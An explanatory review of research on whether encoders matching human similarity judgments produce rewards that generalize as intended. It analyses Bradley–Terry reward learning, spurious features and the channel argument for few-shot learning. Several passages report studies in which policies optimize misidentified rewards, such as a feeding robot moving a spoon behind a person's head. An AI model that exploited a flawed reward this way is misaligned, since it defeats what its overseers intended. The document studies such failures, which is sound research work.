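# Evidence on whether human-aligned encoders yield rewards that generalize as intended

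## How an encoder shapes the reward learned on top of it

Reward learning methods teach a machine what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. People compare, demonstrate or correct behaviour, and a program uses that feedback to fit a reward function, which gives every behaviour a number. Reinforcement learning then searches by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. Engineers train robots and language models this way.

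A reward function usually sits on top of an encoder, a network that maps an image, a robot's state or a passage of text to a vector called an embedding. People can give feedback on only a few situations, but the reward must rank behaviour in many others. That ranking depends a good deal on which inputs the encoder places close together. This motivates the idea that an encoder that places inputs close together when people consider them similar will yield rewards that generalize to new situations as people intended.

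### Putting a reward on an encoder

Most encoders come out of earlier training on large collections of images or text. Developers often keep such an encoder frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while a smaller model learns on top. The simplest smaller model is linear:

r(x) = w · h(x)

Here h(x) is the embedding of the input x, and w holds one weight for each coordinate of the embedding. Many language reward models have this form (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*), though developers commonly train the encoder along with w.

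A visual reward function needs no fitted weights beyond the encoder's. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, give a simple example in which the reward is minus the squared distance between the embeddings of the robot's current camera image and an expert's goal image. The reward then depends entirely on how far apart the encoder places the two images.

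A preference-based reward comes from people's choices between pairs or sets of behaviours. The standard way to fit one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns two rewards into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For a robot, r(A) is the reward summed over all the steps of run A. The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two runs' rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's is higher by 1, and about 95% when A's is higher by 3. Training adjusts w to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

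With the encoder frozen, Razin and colleagues work out what one training step does to an input outside the training set. Its reward changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

So a new behaviour gains reward to the extent that its embedding points in the same direction as the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected behaviours. The formula uses nothing else about the new behaviour, so if the embedding contains no information about some property, a reward learned on that frozen encoder can't depend on it, however many preferences are used in training.

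Problems arise under distribution shift, when people use a model in situations that differ from those it was trained on. Intended generalization means that the reward ranks behaviours in these new situations as the people who gave the feedback would. That ranking depends on a purpose, and what counts as similar can change with the purpose. *GIFT* (2026) builds a method on this observation. When the inferred intent is to pack art supplies, a language model matches modelling clay, which was absent from training, to a paintbrush, which the reward already covers. The learned reward does not change.

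### Measuring human agreement

Human agreement is how closely an encoder's similarity structure matches human similarity judgments on the same items. A human-aligned encoder has high human agreement, whether or not it was trained for it. The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists five things a researcher chooses when comparing two systems: the data, the systems, the measurements, the embeddings inferred from those measurements, and the function that compares the embeddings. A human agreement score therefore depends on the items and the measure as well as the encoder.

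Triplet agreement is one of three common measures of how well an encoder matches human judgments. A similarity triplet is a judgment that item i is more like j than like k. The encoder agrees if its embedding h(i) is closer to h(j) than to h(k). Triplet agreement is the share of triplets on which the encoder agrees, and random guessing would score one half. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) define the measure formally in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* and calculate that 100 images yield 485,100 distinct triplets.

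The other two measures compare a similarity matrix from people with one from the encoder. A similarity matrix is a table with a similarity value for every pair of items. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so it reflects how much more alike one pair is than another. Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. In practice, Spearman and triplet agreement are nearly interchangeable. Across the models that Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested, the two correlated at 0.992, compared with 0.824 for Pearson and triplet agreement.

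### When two features always vary together

Suppose a robot pushes objects across a table, and a person prefers runs in which the objects move together. (*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar "grouping" task.) The feature f1 is 1 when the objects stay together and 0 when they scatter. By accident, the objects are red (f2 = 1) in every preferred training run and blue (f2 = 0) in every rejected one. The encoder represents both features but scales colour by a factor s, so the embedding is (f1, s·f2).

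A linear reward on this encoder is w1·f1 + w2·s·f2. In each training pair, the chosen run scores 1 higher on both f1 and f2, so its reward is higher by w1 + s·w2. All choices of w1 and w2 that give the same value of this sum fit the person's choices equally well. They include a reward that values only grouping, one that values only colour, and a range of mixtures of the two.

The fitting procedure breaks the tie. Razin and colleagues show that gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss, with the encoder frozen, ends up pointing in the same direction as the smallest weight vector that ranks every training pair correctly by a margin of at least 1. Here that means minimizing w1² + w2² subject to w1 + s·w2 ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets the condition lies along (1, s):

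w1 = 1 / (1 + s²),  w2 = s / (1 + s²)

Putting these weights back into the reward gives (f1 + s²·f2) / (1 + s²). The denominator does not affect any ranking, so the learned reward is in effect

f1 + s²·f2

The scale appears squared because it acts twice. A larger colour coordinate attracts a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies the larger coordinate.

Now let the features conflict. One new run keeps blue objects together, and another scatters red ones.

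| Scale of colour, s | Reward for grouped, blue | Reward for scattered, red | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | grouped |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | grouped |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | scattered |

At s = 0.3, colour carries about 8% of the weight, so the intended feature easily outweighs it. Above s = 1, colour outweighs the intended feature. Only the encoder differs between rows; the preferences, loss and training accuracy are the same. A visual reward function based on distance to a goal image also changes which run it favours at s = 1. If the goal image shows red objects together, the grouped blue run is at squared distance s² from it and the scattered red run is at squared distance 1, so the blue run is closer only when s is below 1.

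The example also shows why one might expect agreement with human judgments to help. If a person judges a grouped red run to be more like a grouped blue run than a scattered red one, the encoder matches that judgment exactly when s is below 1, which is also exactly when the reward generalizes as intended. But agreement helps here only because the person judged similarity by what matters for the task. Someone who goes by how the pictures look might well pick the scattered red run, and an encoder trained to match that answer would produce the wrong reward.

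Adding one training pair to the toy case, in which a grouped blue run beats a scattered red one, changes the smallest solution to w = (1, 0), so colour has no weight whatever the value of s. With a linear reward and clean feedback, the encoder's scale therefore matters where the feedback is ambiguous. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for classifiers trained on datasets with two partly correlated features, one of which was amplified. Linear models stayed relatively unbiased. Networks with even a single nonlinear hidden layer relied more on the amplified feature when both features predicted the label equally well. With enough amplification, deep networks relied more on it even when it predicted the label less well.

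Linear models can also be biased toward accidental features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse features by their eigenvalues. In a linear network, a feature's eigenvalue is large when the training inputs are large on average along its direction. Networks learn features with large eigenvalues faster, and when most training examples share an accidental feature, that feature also keeps more influence after training ends. This lasting influence comes from the scatter of examples within each cluster and vanishes when the scatter is tiny. Hermann and colleagues assume small scatter in their proof that linear networks are unbiased, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

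*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated experiment close to the worked example, in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour; at test time the researchers swapped the colours. They fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward to each of four tasks. Accuracy after the swap ranged from 0.54 to 0.99 when the input was the simulator's state variables, and from 0.05 to 0.61 when it was camera images. On the pulling task, both versions scored 1.00 before the swap. Afterwards the state-based reward scored 0.87 and the image-based one 0.05, which means the image-based reward picked the wrong cube almost every time. This is strong evidence that the form of the input can determine which of two well-fitting rewards is learned. It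 is weaker evidence about encoders themselves, because the encoders were trained along with the reward, images and states used different kinds of network, and a program supplied the preferences. The researchers also did not measure human agreement.

### The chain from agreement to behaviour

To get from a similarity score to a well-behaved machine, four claims have to hold in a row:

1. The encoder agrees with people on the kind of items the reward will meet.
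2. That agreement brings accuracy in few-shot learning, which means learning a new class or task from a handful of labelled examples.
3. Few-shot accuracy carries over to the accuracy of a reward under distribution shift.
4. A reward that ranks behaviours accurately produces a policy that does what people wanted.

Most studies test only one of these links. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models on agreement with humans and few-shot classification, but their experiment did not involve a reward. Hwang and colleagues compared reward accuracy with policy success and found that, in their cube tasks, policies were generally more successful when the reward was more accurate.

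That last link often fails elsewhere. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward to some 52,000 simulated preferences on an arm-reaching task. The reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, nearly all the training runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured a lower signed distance when it should have favoured a lower absolute distance, and the robot learned to carry the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. The two distances had agreed in the training data, much like grouping and colour above, and optimization drove the robot to the places where they differ.

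Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that the problem is general. A sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions on which the policy can still be bad. The same problem occurs in language models. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark scores, but a policy trained on one kept improving while a policy trained on the other collapsed. The benchmarks lacked predictive validity, meaning that their scores did not predict how well the trained policies would perform.

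Researchers interpret this in three ways. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, Tian and colleagues and *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) hold that a closer match to human representations helps a system generalize as people intend, and the last of these warns that robots will not achieve that match without help. Hu and colleagues focus on whether the embedding makes task information available and arranges it usefully. They predict robot performance from nearest-neighbour accuracy and from linear probes, which are linear models trained on a frozen encoder's embeddings, and do not use human similarity judgments. The sceptical view is that no encoder score can guarantee a good reward. Tien and colleagues and Fluri and colleagues provide support for this view, as do Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), who show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of a reward's errors depends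 on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, neither of which can be detected by testing the encoder alone.

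## The case that agreement with people helps a model learn from few examples

The main argument that human agreement speeds up learning comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who treat teaching as sending messages over a noisy channel. Their theory predicts that encoders that agree closely with people and encoders that disagree almost completely should learn new classes equally well from few examples, while those in between should do worst. They then compared 491 vision models and reported that pattern. This is the best-known evidence for the second link in the chain, from agreement to few-shot accuracy, but the data fit the theory less well than they first appear to.

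In one thought experiment, a 16th-century alchemist watches a modern chemist carry out a reaction. Both see the same reaction, but the alchemist groups substances differently and so learns little from the chemist's examples.

### Teaching over a noisy channel

A teacher and a student each have their own embedding of a shared set of objects. The teacher also sees a new object that the student can't see, and tries to convey where it belongs. The teacher can send only one-bit answers to triplet questions, for instance that the new animal is more like the horse than the frog. The student then finds the horse and the frog in its own embedding and rules out the half of the space nearer to the frog.

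If a model and a person agree on every triplet, the number of answers needed to place a new object grows in proportion to d · log(n), where n is the number of objects they already share and d is the number of dimensions. In one dimension this is a binary search. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so it takes about ten answers to place a new object among 1,024 known objects on a line.

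Now let the embeddings differ. Let ε be the probability that a random triplet comes out the other way round in the student's embedding, so that ε is 1 minus triplet agreement. Each of the teacher's answers then misleads the student with probability ε. Information theorists call a line that flips each bit with a fixed probability a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity, the largest number of useful bits it can carry per bit sent, is

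C(ε) = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε · log₂(ε) − (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

H(ε) measures the student's uncertainty about whether a given bit was flipped. The teacher must send at least 1/C(ε) bits to convey one useful bit.

| ε | Triplet agreement | Capacity | Triplets needed, relative to ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
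| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.9 |

The binary search needs ten answers if all of them are correct, at least 19 if each answer is wrong with probability ε = 0.1, and at least 84 if ε = 0.3. As ε approaches one half, the number of triplets needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between them, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. When ε is exactly one half, the answers carry no information.

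The last two rows mirror the earlier ones because a student can use consistent disagreement. If its embedding reverses nine triplets in ten, the student can reverse every message it receives, and then only one in ten is wrong. A graph of learning speed against agreement is therefore U-shaped, and learning is slowest when agreement is one half.

Ordinary training data consists of class labels, not triplets. Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain in a later summary of this work, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, that each label is a set of triplets. The label "tiger" means that an image is closer to tigers than to zebras, closer to tigers than to horses, and so on for the other classes. A student that needs fewer triplets should therefore need fewer labelled images.

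They extend the theory to distribution shift by treating it as learning with no new examples, and again predict a U-shaped curve, provided the shift doesn't change the teacher's own similarity judgments. For adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model but not a person, they prove that robustness should instead rise steadily with agreement.

### What the argument assumes

The proof shows that a student with ε = 0.3 needs at least a certain number of triplets, and that a student with ε = 0.1 has a smaller minimum. The conclusion that the second student needs fewer triplets doesn't strictly follow, because that student might need far more than its minimum. Coding theory partly supports the conclusion, since a well-designed code can get close to the minimum for long messages. But such a code relies on redundancy chosen to suit the channel, and a person labelling photographs does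 not choose labels to suit the encoder's errors.

The channel also flips bits independently, whereas a trained encoder's disagreements with people are fixed. If it places the horse nearer to the frog than to the dog, it does so every time, so repeating the message won't help. Its disagreements also tend to cluster. Suppose ε averages 0.1 because the encoder places one new object in five at random (ε = 0.5) and the rest perfectly. The teacher can then teach four fifths of the objects without sending extra bits, but can't teach the remaining fifth at all. If the same ε were spread evenly, every object would be learnable with 1.9 times as many bits. This difference matters a great deal to someone building a reward on the encoder, but the average ε is the same in both cases.

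Clustered disagreement can also be easier to correct than random noise. If an encoder gives colour too much weight, labelled examples in which colour is misleading can teach a linear probe to discount it, as one extra training pair did in the grouping example. In that case, the encoder's ε overstates the difficulty of learning from few examples.

The left arm of the U also requires a student that can account for its disagreement with the teacher, and encoders that reverse most human judgments. Such encoders are very hard to get geometrically. Take two groups of n objects, where people find the members of each group alike. To reverse those judgments, an encoder must place members of the same group farther apart than members of different groups. With straight-line distance, the average squared distance within groups can be at most n/(n − 1) times the average between groups. For groups of 20,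 that is a difference of about 5%. An encoder could in principle reverse nearly all the triplets, but only by tiny margins, and nothing in ordinary training favors this. A low-agreement encoder is much more likely to have similarities that have little to do with people's, which would put it near ε = 0.5, at the bottom of the U rather than the top of its left arm.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths limit their argument to tasks that people designed or can easily solve. For protein folding or drug design, they think an encoder should match the laws of the domain instead, because human similarity judgments may not be a useful guide there.

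### The test on 491 vision models

The 491 models are all classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To score their agreement with people, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used over 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 participants. The judgments cover six sets of images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. These sets come from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017). Each model's score is its average Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation or triplet agreement over the six sets.

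The few-shot test used CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers froze the encoder, trained a linear probe or a small neural network on 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 examples per class, and tested it on the remaining images. They measured robustness by accuracy on three harder variants of ImageNet, with no further training. ImageNet-A contains images that most ImageNet models misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, statues and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

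The comparison on these three sets is between the five models that agreed most with people, the five closest to the sample mean and the five that agreed least. The figures are the percentage of images for which a model's top prediction was correct.

| Test set | Agreement measure | Top five | Middle five | Bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-A | triplet | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
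| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-R | triplet | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | triplet | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

The top five models score highest in every row and the middle five score lowest, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. The top five beat the bottom five by only about four points on ImageNet-R and three on ImageNet-Sketch when ranked by triplet agreement, the measure used in the theorem. Pearson correlation gives the strongest results throughout. It uses how similar people find two images, which the triplet theory ignores, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that they would have to extend the theory to include this.

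These group averages do not correct for the models' ImageNet accuracy, which across the sample correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, 0.82 on ImageNet-R and 0.86 on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet accuracy also has a weak U-shaped relationship with agreement, so models with the lowest and highest agreement tend to be better classifiers. Some of the U shape in the table would therefore appear even if agreement had no effect.

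The ImageNet-A results are the most suspicious. The theory predicts that robustness to adversarial examples rises steadily with alignment, but the dip in the middle is deepest on ImageNet-A, where the five least aligned models score three times as high as the middle five. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that classification error is a crude proxy for the quantity in their proof and may reintroduce the U shape. A difference in general ability between the groups would be a simpler explanation.

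### What the correlations measure

For their correlations, Sucholutsky and Griffiths do adjust for ImageNet accuracy. To capture a U, they correlate accuracy with the squared distance of a model's agreement from the sample mean, measured in standard deviations:

z² = ((agreement − mean) / standard deviation)²

On the three harder test sets, the correlations with z² range from 0.11 to 0.24, so z² accounts for about 1% to 6% of the variance. With 491 models, even the smallest correlation is statistically significant, but many of the models are closely related, so they are not 491 independent data points.

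A positive correlation between accuracy and z² means that models with unusually high or low agreement tend to be more accurate. It does not mean that accuracy rises with agreement. It also does not establish a U-shaped relationship, because a lopsided sample can produce the same result. Suppose four models have an agreement of 0.3, a fifth has 0.8, and each model's accuracy equals its agreement. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so z² is 0.25 for the first four and 4 for the fifth. Accuracy then correlates perfectly with z², although its relationship with agreement is a straight line. More generally, when accuracy rises linearly with agreement, its correlation with z² is positive whenever the agreement scores have a long upper tail.

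In the real data, however, the bottom five do beat the middle five. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report positive correlations with agreement itself, which are weak for few-shot learning but mostly significant. The data seem to show both a general upward trend and some excess at the low end, and the z² figures can't separate the two.

The effect is larger for few-shot learning. By the study's estimate, agreement can predict about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy when the human judgments cover images similar to those in the task. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is respectable given how many other differences there are between the models. ImageNet accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.68 with one-shot accuracy on CIFAR images, which corresponds to 46% of the variance. If the 20% figure was adjusted for ImageNet accuracy in the same way as the study's other correlations,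 it applies only to the remaining 54% of the variance, and agreement predicts about 11% of the total.

The effect shrank on images unlike the ones people had judged. It was smaller on FMNIST (greyscale clothing pictures) and smaller still on MNIST (handwritten digits), though significant on both. ImageNet accuracy, the obvious alternative predictor, barely correlated with one-shot accuracy on these datasets (0.10 and 0.07). This favours agreement, which kept some predictive power. But a reward has to hold up under distribution shift, and the agreement score became less predictive under that shift.

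### Whether the low scorers are on the left arm

Under the theorem, performance is worst at ε = 0.5, but the study places "medium" agreement at the sample mean. The data support the theorem only if that mean is close to 0.5 and the lowest scorers have triplet agreement well below 0.5.

In an appendix, Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that older and weaker models have "alignment near 0.5", without naming the measure. If they mean triplet agreement, these models would match human similarity judgments no more often than chance. That would be hard to reconcile with earlier work by Peterson and colleagues, who found significant correlations between human judgments and the final layers of convolutional networks (a standard design for image models) on the same images.

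If they mean a Pearson correlation, the picture changes. When similarity values are normally distributed, two systems whose values correlate at ρ will rank two pairs of images in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At ρ = 0.5 this gives two thirds, so ε is about one third and the theory implies about 12 times as many triplets as with perfect agreement. A model with ρ = 0.2 has an ε of about 0.44 and needs about 84 times as many. Every positive correlation falls on the right-hand side of the U. On this reading, the theory predicts that the bottom five learn slowest. But they did better than the middle five, so the left arm of the study's U would count against the channel argument. This second reading seems more likely, given the correlations that Peterson and colleagues found.

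In *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) compared 569 models from the same software library with human judgments on three of the six image sets. They single out BEiT, an image transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, for its high ImageNet accuracy and low agreement with those judgments. The 491 models include four versions of BEiT. If all four are among the five models that agree least with people, the results for that group mostly reflect one family of strong models.

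Such a model can agree poorly with people and still classify accurately, because the agreement score uses the embedding's coordinates without reweighting them, while a classifier can learn to weight the useful ones and ignore the rest. An embedding could contain everything needed to tell a cat from a dog and still have distances that mostly reflect lighting or background. The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* describes an earlier study in which most vision models agreed poorly with people, but a learned linear transformation of their embeddings could narrow the gap, so much of the relevant information was already there. The channel model leaves out this difference between having information and arranging it as people do. The difference matters most for visual reward functions, which use the embedding's distances directly.

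### Comparisons within model families

Comparisons between closely related models remove some of the confusion, because fewer things differ. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report several, and agreement and few-shot accuracy often move separately:

- Deeper ResNets agreed more with people but were no better at few-shot learning. In ResNet-RS, a revised version of the design, more depth improved few-shot learning but not agreement.
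- Larger Swin Transformers improved on both.
- Batch normalization, a technique that steadies training, lowered agreement in the older VGG networks and slightly raised few-shot accuracy.
- Pruning EfficientNet models, which means removing some of their connections, slightly lowered agreement and left few-shot accuracy about the same.

Two changes to training raised both agreement with people and the ability to learn from few examples across the sample: knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet. The larger dataset is a plausible common cause. Seeing many more kinds of object may help a model learn new classes from fewer examples and also arrange objects more as people do, without the human-like arrangement contributing to the learning. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy removes only the part of the dataset's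 effect that is reflected in that accuracy.

### Agreement and ability in other vision models

Other researchers have asked whether better models agree more with people. The answer varies with the images and the type of judgment.

Marjieh and colleagues found that, for pairs of animals, vegetables or pieces of furniture, a model's agreement with people correlated modestly with its ImageNet accuracy (0.26) and with the logarithm of its size (0.39). Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, observed that newer classifiers had gained accuracy without gaining agreement. The full title of *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) similarly says that improved accuracy does not bring better predictions of perceptual similarity. *Human alignment of neural network representations* used an odd-one-out task with three images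 and found that training data and training objective affected agreement, while model size and architecture made essentially no difference.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that models' agreement with people about distorted photographs fell with larger models, more passes over the training images, stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and stronger regularization (measures against overfitting). All of these usually improve classification. The study drew on a collection of over 50,000 vision transformers. It compared how far each distortion moved an image's encoding with people's ratings of the distorted images, using 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths.

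This result may not count against the idea that agreement helps, because the kind of judgment matters. A person rating image quality is supposed to notice noise or blur, which a classifier is supposed to ignore because a blurred dog is still a dog. An encoder could therefore lose agreement on this test by learning to disregard what is irrelevant to its task. The result does rule out treating agreement as a single quantity. The same change to a model could raise its agreement with people about which animals are alike and lower its agreement about which pictures look damaged.

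Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do machines fail like humans?*, found something similar for errors. They sorted distorted images by how difficult people found them and asked which models made human-like mistakes. The ranking of convolutional networks and vision transformers reversed between moderately and very difficult images. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but none matched people as well as people matched one another.

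*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the link between agreement and robustness. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures that targeted them. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice matches one of the two disagreeing classifiers, so the result shows only that no classifier stood out as more human-like than the others.

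The more informative test used 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.9% of the time. Agreement with people did not correlate significantly with model size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15).

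This result is weak evidence against the claim by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that agreement predicts adversarial robustness. With only 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss one as small as those in the 491-model study. Reznik and colleagues also measured agreement using choices between two categories rather than similarity judgments, and robustness using resistance to small deliberate changes in an image rather than accuracy on ImageNet-A. Their result shows that engineers can make a classifier highly robust to such changes and still leave it well short of human agreement, but it provides little evidence about whether raising agreement would make a classifier more robust.

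*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested something closer to reward learning. People learned from natural images which category an object belonged to, or which of several options gave the largest reward. Almost all the pretrained models tested generalized above chance and predicted people's behaviour. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did best. However, the experimenters defined the categories and rewards using dimensions from human similarity judgments, which favours encoders that recover those dimensions. The result therefore applies to rewards that depend on the same features people use to judge similarity.

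### How far "sufficient but not necessary" holds

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to learn from limited data and generalize well. Showing that agreement is often sufficient requires different evidence from showing that it is not necessary.

BEiT and the bottom five models do well despite low agreement with people, which shows that agreement is not necessary for learning from few examples. This holds even if the channel theory is wrong about why those models do well. A later summary by the same two researchers nonetheless calls agreement a prerequisite for value alignment, meaning that a machine's values match people's. The few-shot results don't support that stronger claim, which would need evidence from tasks that involve values.

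"Sufficient" is harder to defend, because it implies that an encoder with high agreement will reliably do well. The evidence is an average over the five highest scorers and a correlation that leaves most of the variance unexplained. The ResNets that gained agreement without getting better at few-shot learning show that more agreement does not always bring more few-shot accuracy. The data fit a weaker claim, that among existing image classifiers, those with the highest agreement on everyday objects tend to be better at learning other everyday objects from few examples.

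Sucholutsky and Griffiths also give practical advice that depends on the left arm of the U-shaped curve. They warn that raising agreement into the medium range can hurt performance, and suggest that developers who can't reach high agreement may do better to avoid agreement altogether. This doesn't follow if the lowest scorers do well because they are strong models with unusual training, since lowering an ordinary encoder's agreement would not turn it into BEiT. Comparing finished models also can't show what would happen if someone changed one model's agreement and left the rest of the model alone. Researchers do something closer to that when they tune an encoder on human judgments, as in AligNet and the work with the NIGHTS dataset.

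## The case that agreement with people cannot vouch for a reward

A sceptic could distrust a reward built on an encoder with high human agreement, even if such encoders do learn new classes of object from fewer labels. An agreement score averages over thousands of distinctions, and a reward may depend on a handful that barely affect the average. A reward can also rank nearly all its test data correctly and still train a machine to behave badly.

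### Four triplets in a hundred

Suppose a robot clears a kitchen table for an owner who wants it to carry full cups more carefully than empty ones. Researchers collect 100 similarity triplets on photographs of the table, and 4 of them depend on whether a cup is full. One encoder agrees with people on every triplet except those 4. Another agrees with people on only 80 triplets, but these include all 4 that depend on whether a cup is full.

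By the channel formula, the 96% encoder should need about 1.3 times the minimum number of triplets to learn something new, and the 80% encoder about 3.6 times. But the 80% encoder is the better choice for this owner. If the 96% encoder's embedding contains no trace of fullness, no number of preferences will make a reward depend on it. If the embedding represents fullness faintly, preferences can make the reward depend on it only if they include pairs in which fullness varies separately from the things the encoder represents strongly.

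A score of 96 makes the missing distinction look easier to detect than it would be, because people often disagree about triplets. When the task is to pick the odd one out of three images, random guessing scores 33%, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* gives the highest achievable accuracy as about 67%. An encoder that reached that ceiling on 96 of every 100 triplets and guessed on the other 4 would lose about 1.4 percentage points, and the ceiling is uncertain by about 1 point.

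Human similarity judgments also involve many distinctions at once. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, needed 68 dimensions to summarize 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. If all 68 counted equally, a reward based on one of them would depend on about 1.5% of what an overall score of agreement with people measures. Mahner and colleagues object to single scores because they show how closely a network matches people but not which properties account for the match.

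One possible fix is to score agreement only on the triplets that matter to the reward, but this requires knowing in advance what the reward depends on. The score would then largely test whether the encoder captures task information, which a linear probe could also test.

### When people notice the wrong things

Matching people can also strengthen a feature that the reward should ignore. *Core dimensions of human material perception* analyses over 1.8 million triplet judgments of 600 photographs of materials. The 36 dimensions behind people's choices include "green" and "repetitive". Someone who wants laundry sorted by fabric doesn't care whether a shirt is green, but training an encoder on such judgments can lead it to represent that feature. In the two-feature example, scaling colour up past the intended feature was enough to reverse the reward.

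How often this happens depends on the images. Mahner and colleagues asked raters to classify the dimensions behind the choices of people and of five image networks. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food, while the networks relied more on appearance or on a mixture of the two. Matching people's choices should therefore usually reduce the influence of colour and texture for photographs of everyday objects. The objection is stronger for rewards that compare several ways of handling the same objects. Two attempts to pour nuts from a red cup involve the same kinds of objects, so identifying them doesn't help to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

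There is also more than one human similarity structure to match. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that things can be alike in too many ways for similarity to have a single definition, and the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that people's similarity judgments shift with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The paper's model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people see the three alongside a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe.

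Born and colleagues let the context image change how much each direction of the embedding counts. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% over a model that ignored context. It also helped with encoders that fine-tuning had already brought closer to human judgments, so high overall agreement had not given those encoders the right similarities for each context.

A reward's purpose is also a context, but this doesn't rule out human-aligned encoders. A linear reward has its own weights, which can emphasize whatever matters for the task, as a context does. The encoder only has to make the relevant features available, and the feedback has to identify them.

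### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Several different rewards often fit the same feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible even with infinite data. They treat the feedback as a function f of the true reward R*. A learner that sees all the feedback could still settle on any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). This ambiguity is harmless if every such reward leads to the same policy.

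The remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of feedback. If people compare short stretches of behaviour and make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons fix the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. If people compare only complete runs, the reward can also take any value on steps that no run can reach.

Comparisons without errors carry less information because they reveal only the order of the runs. Three runs worth 0, 1 and 10 produce the same answers as three runs worth 0, 9 and 10. If a robot must choose between the middle run and a gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice if the middle run is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9.

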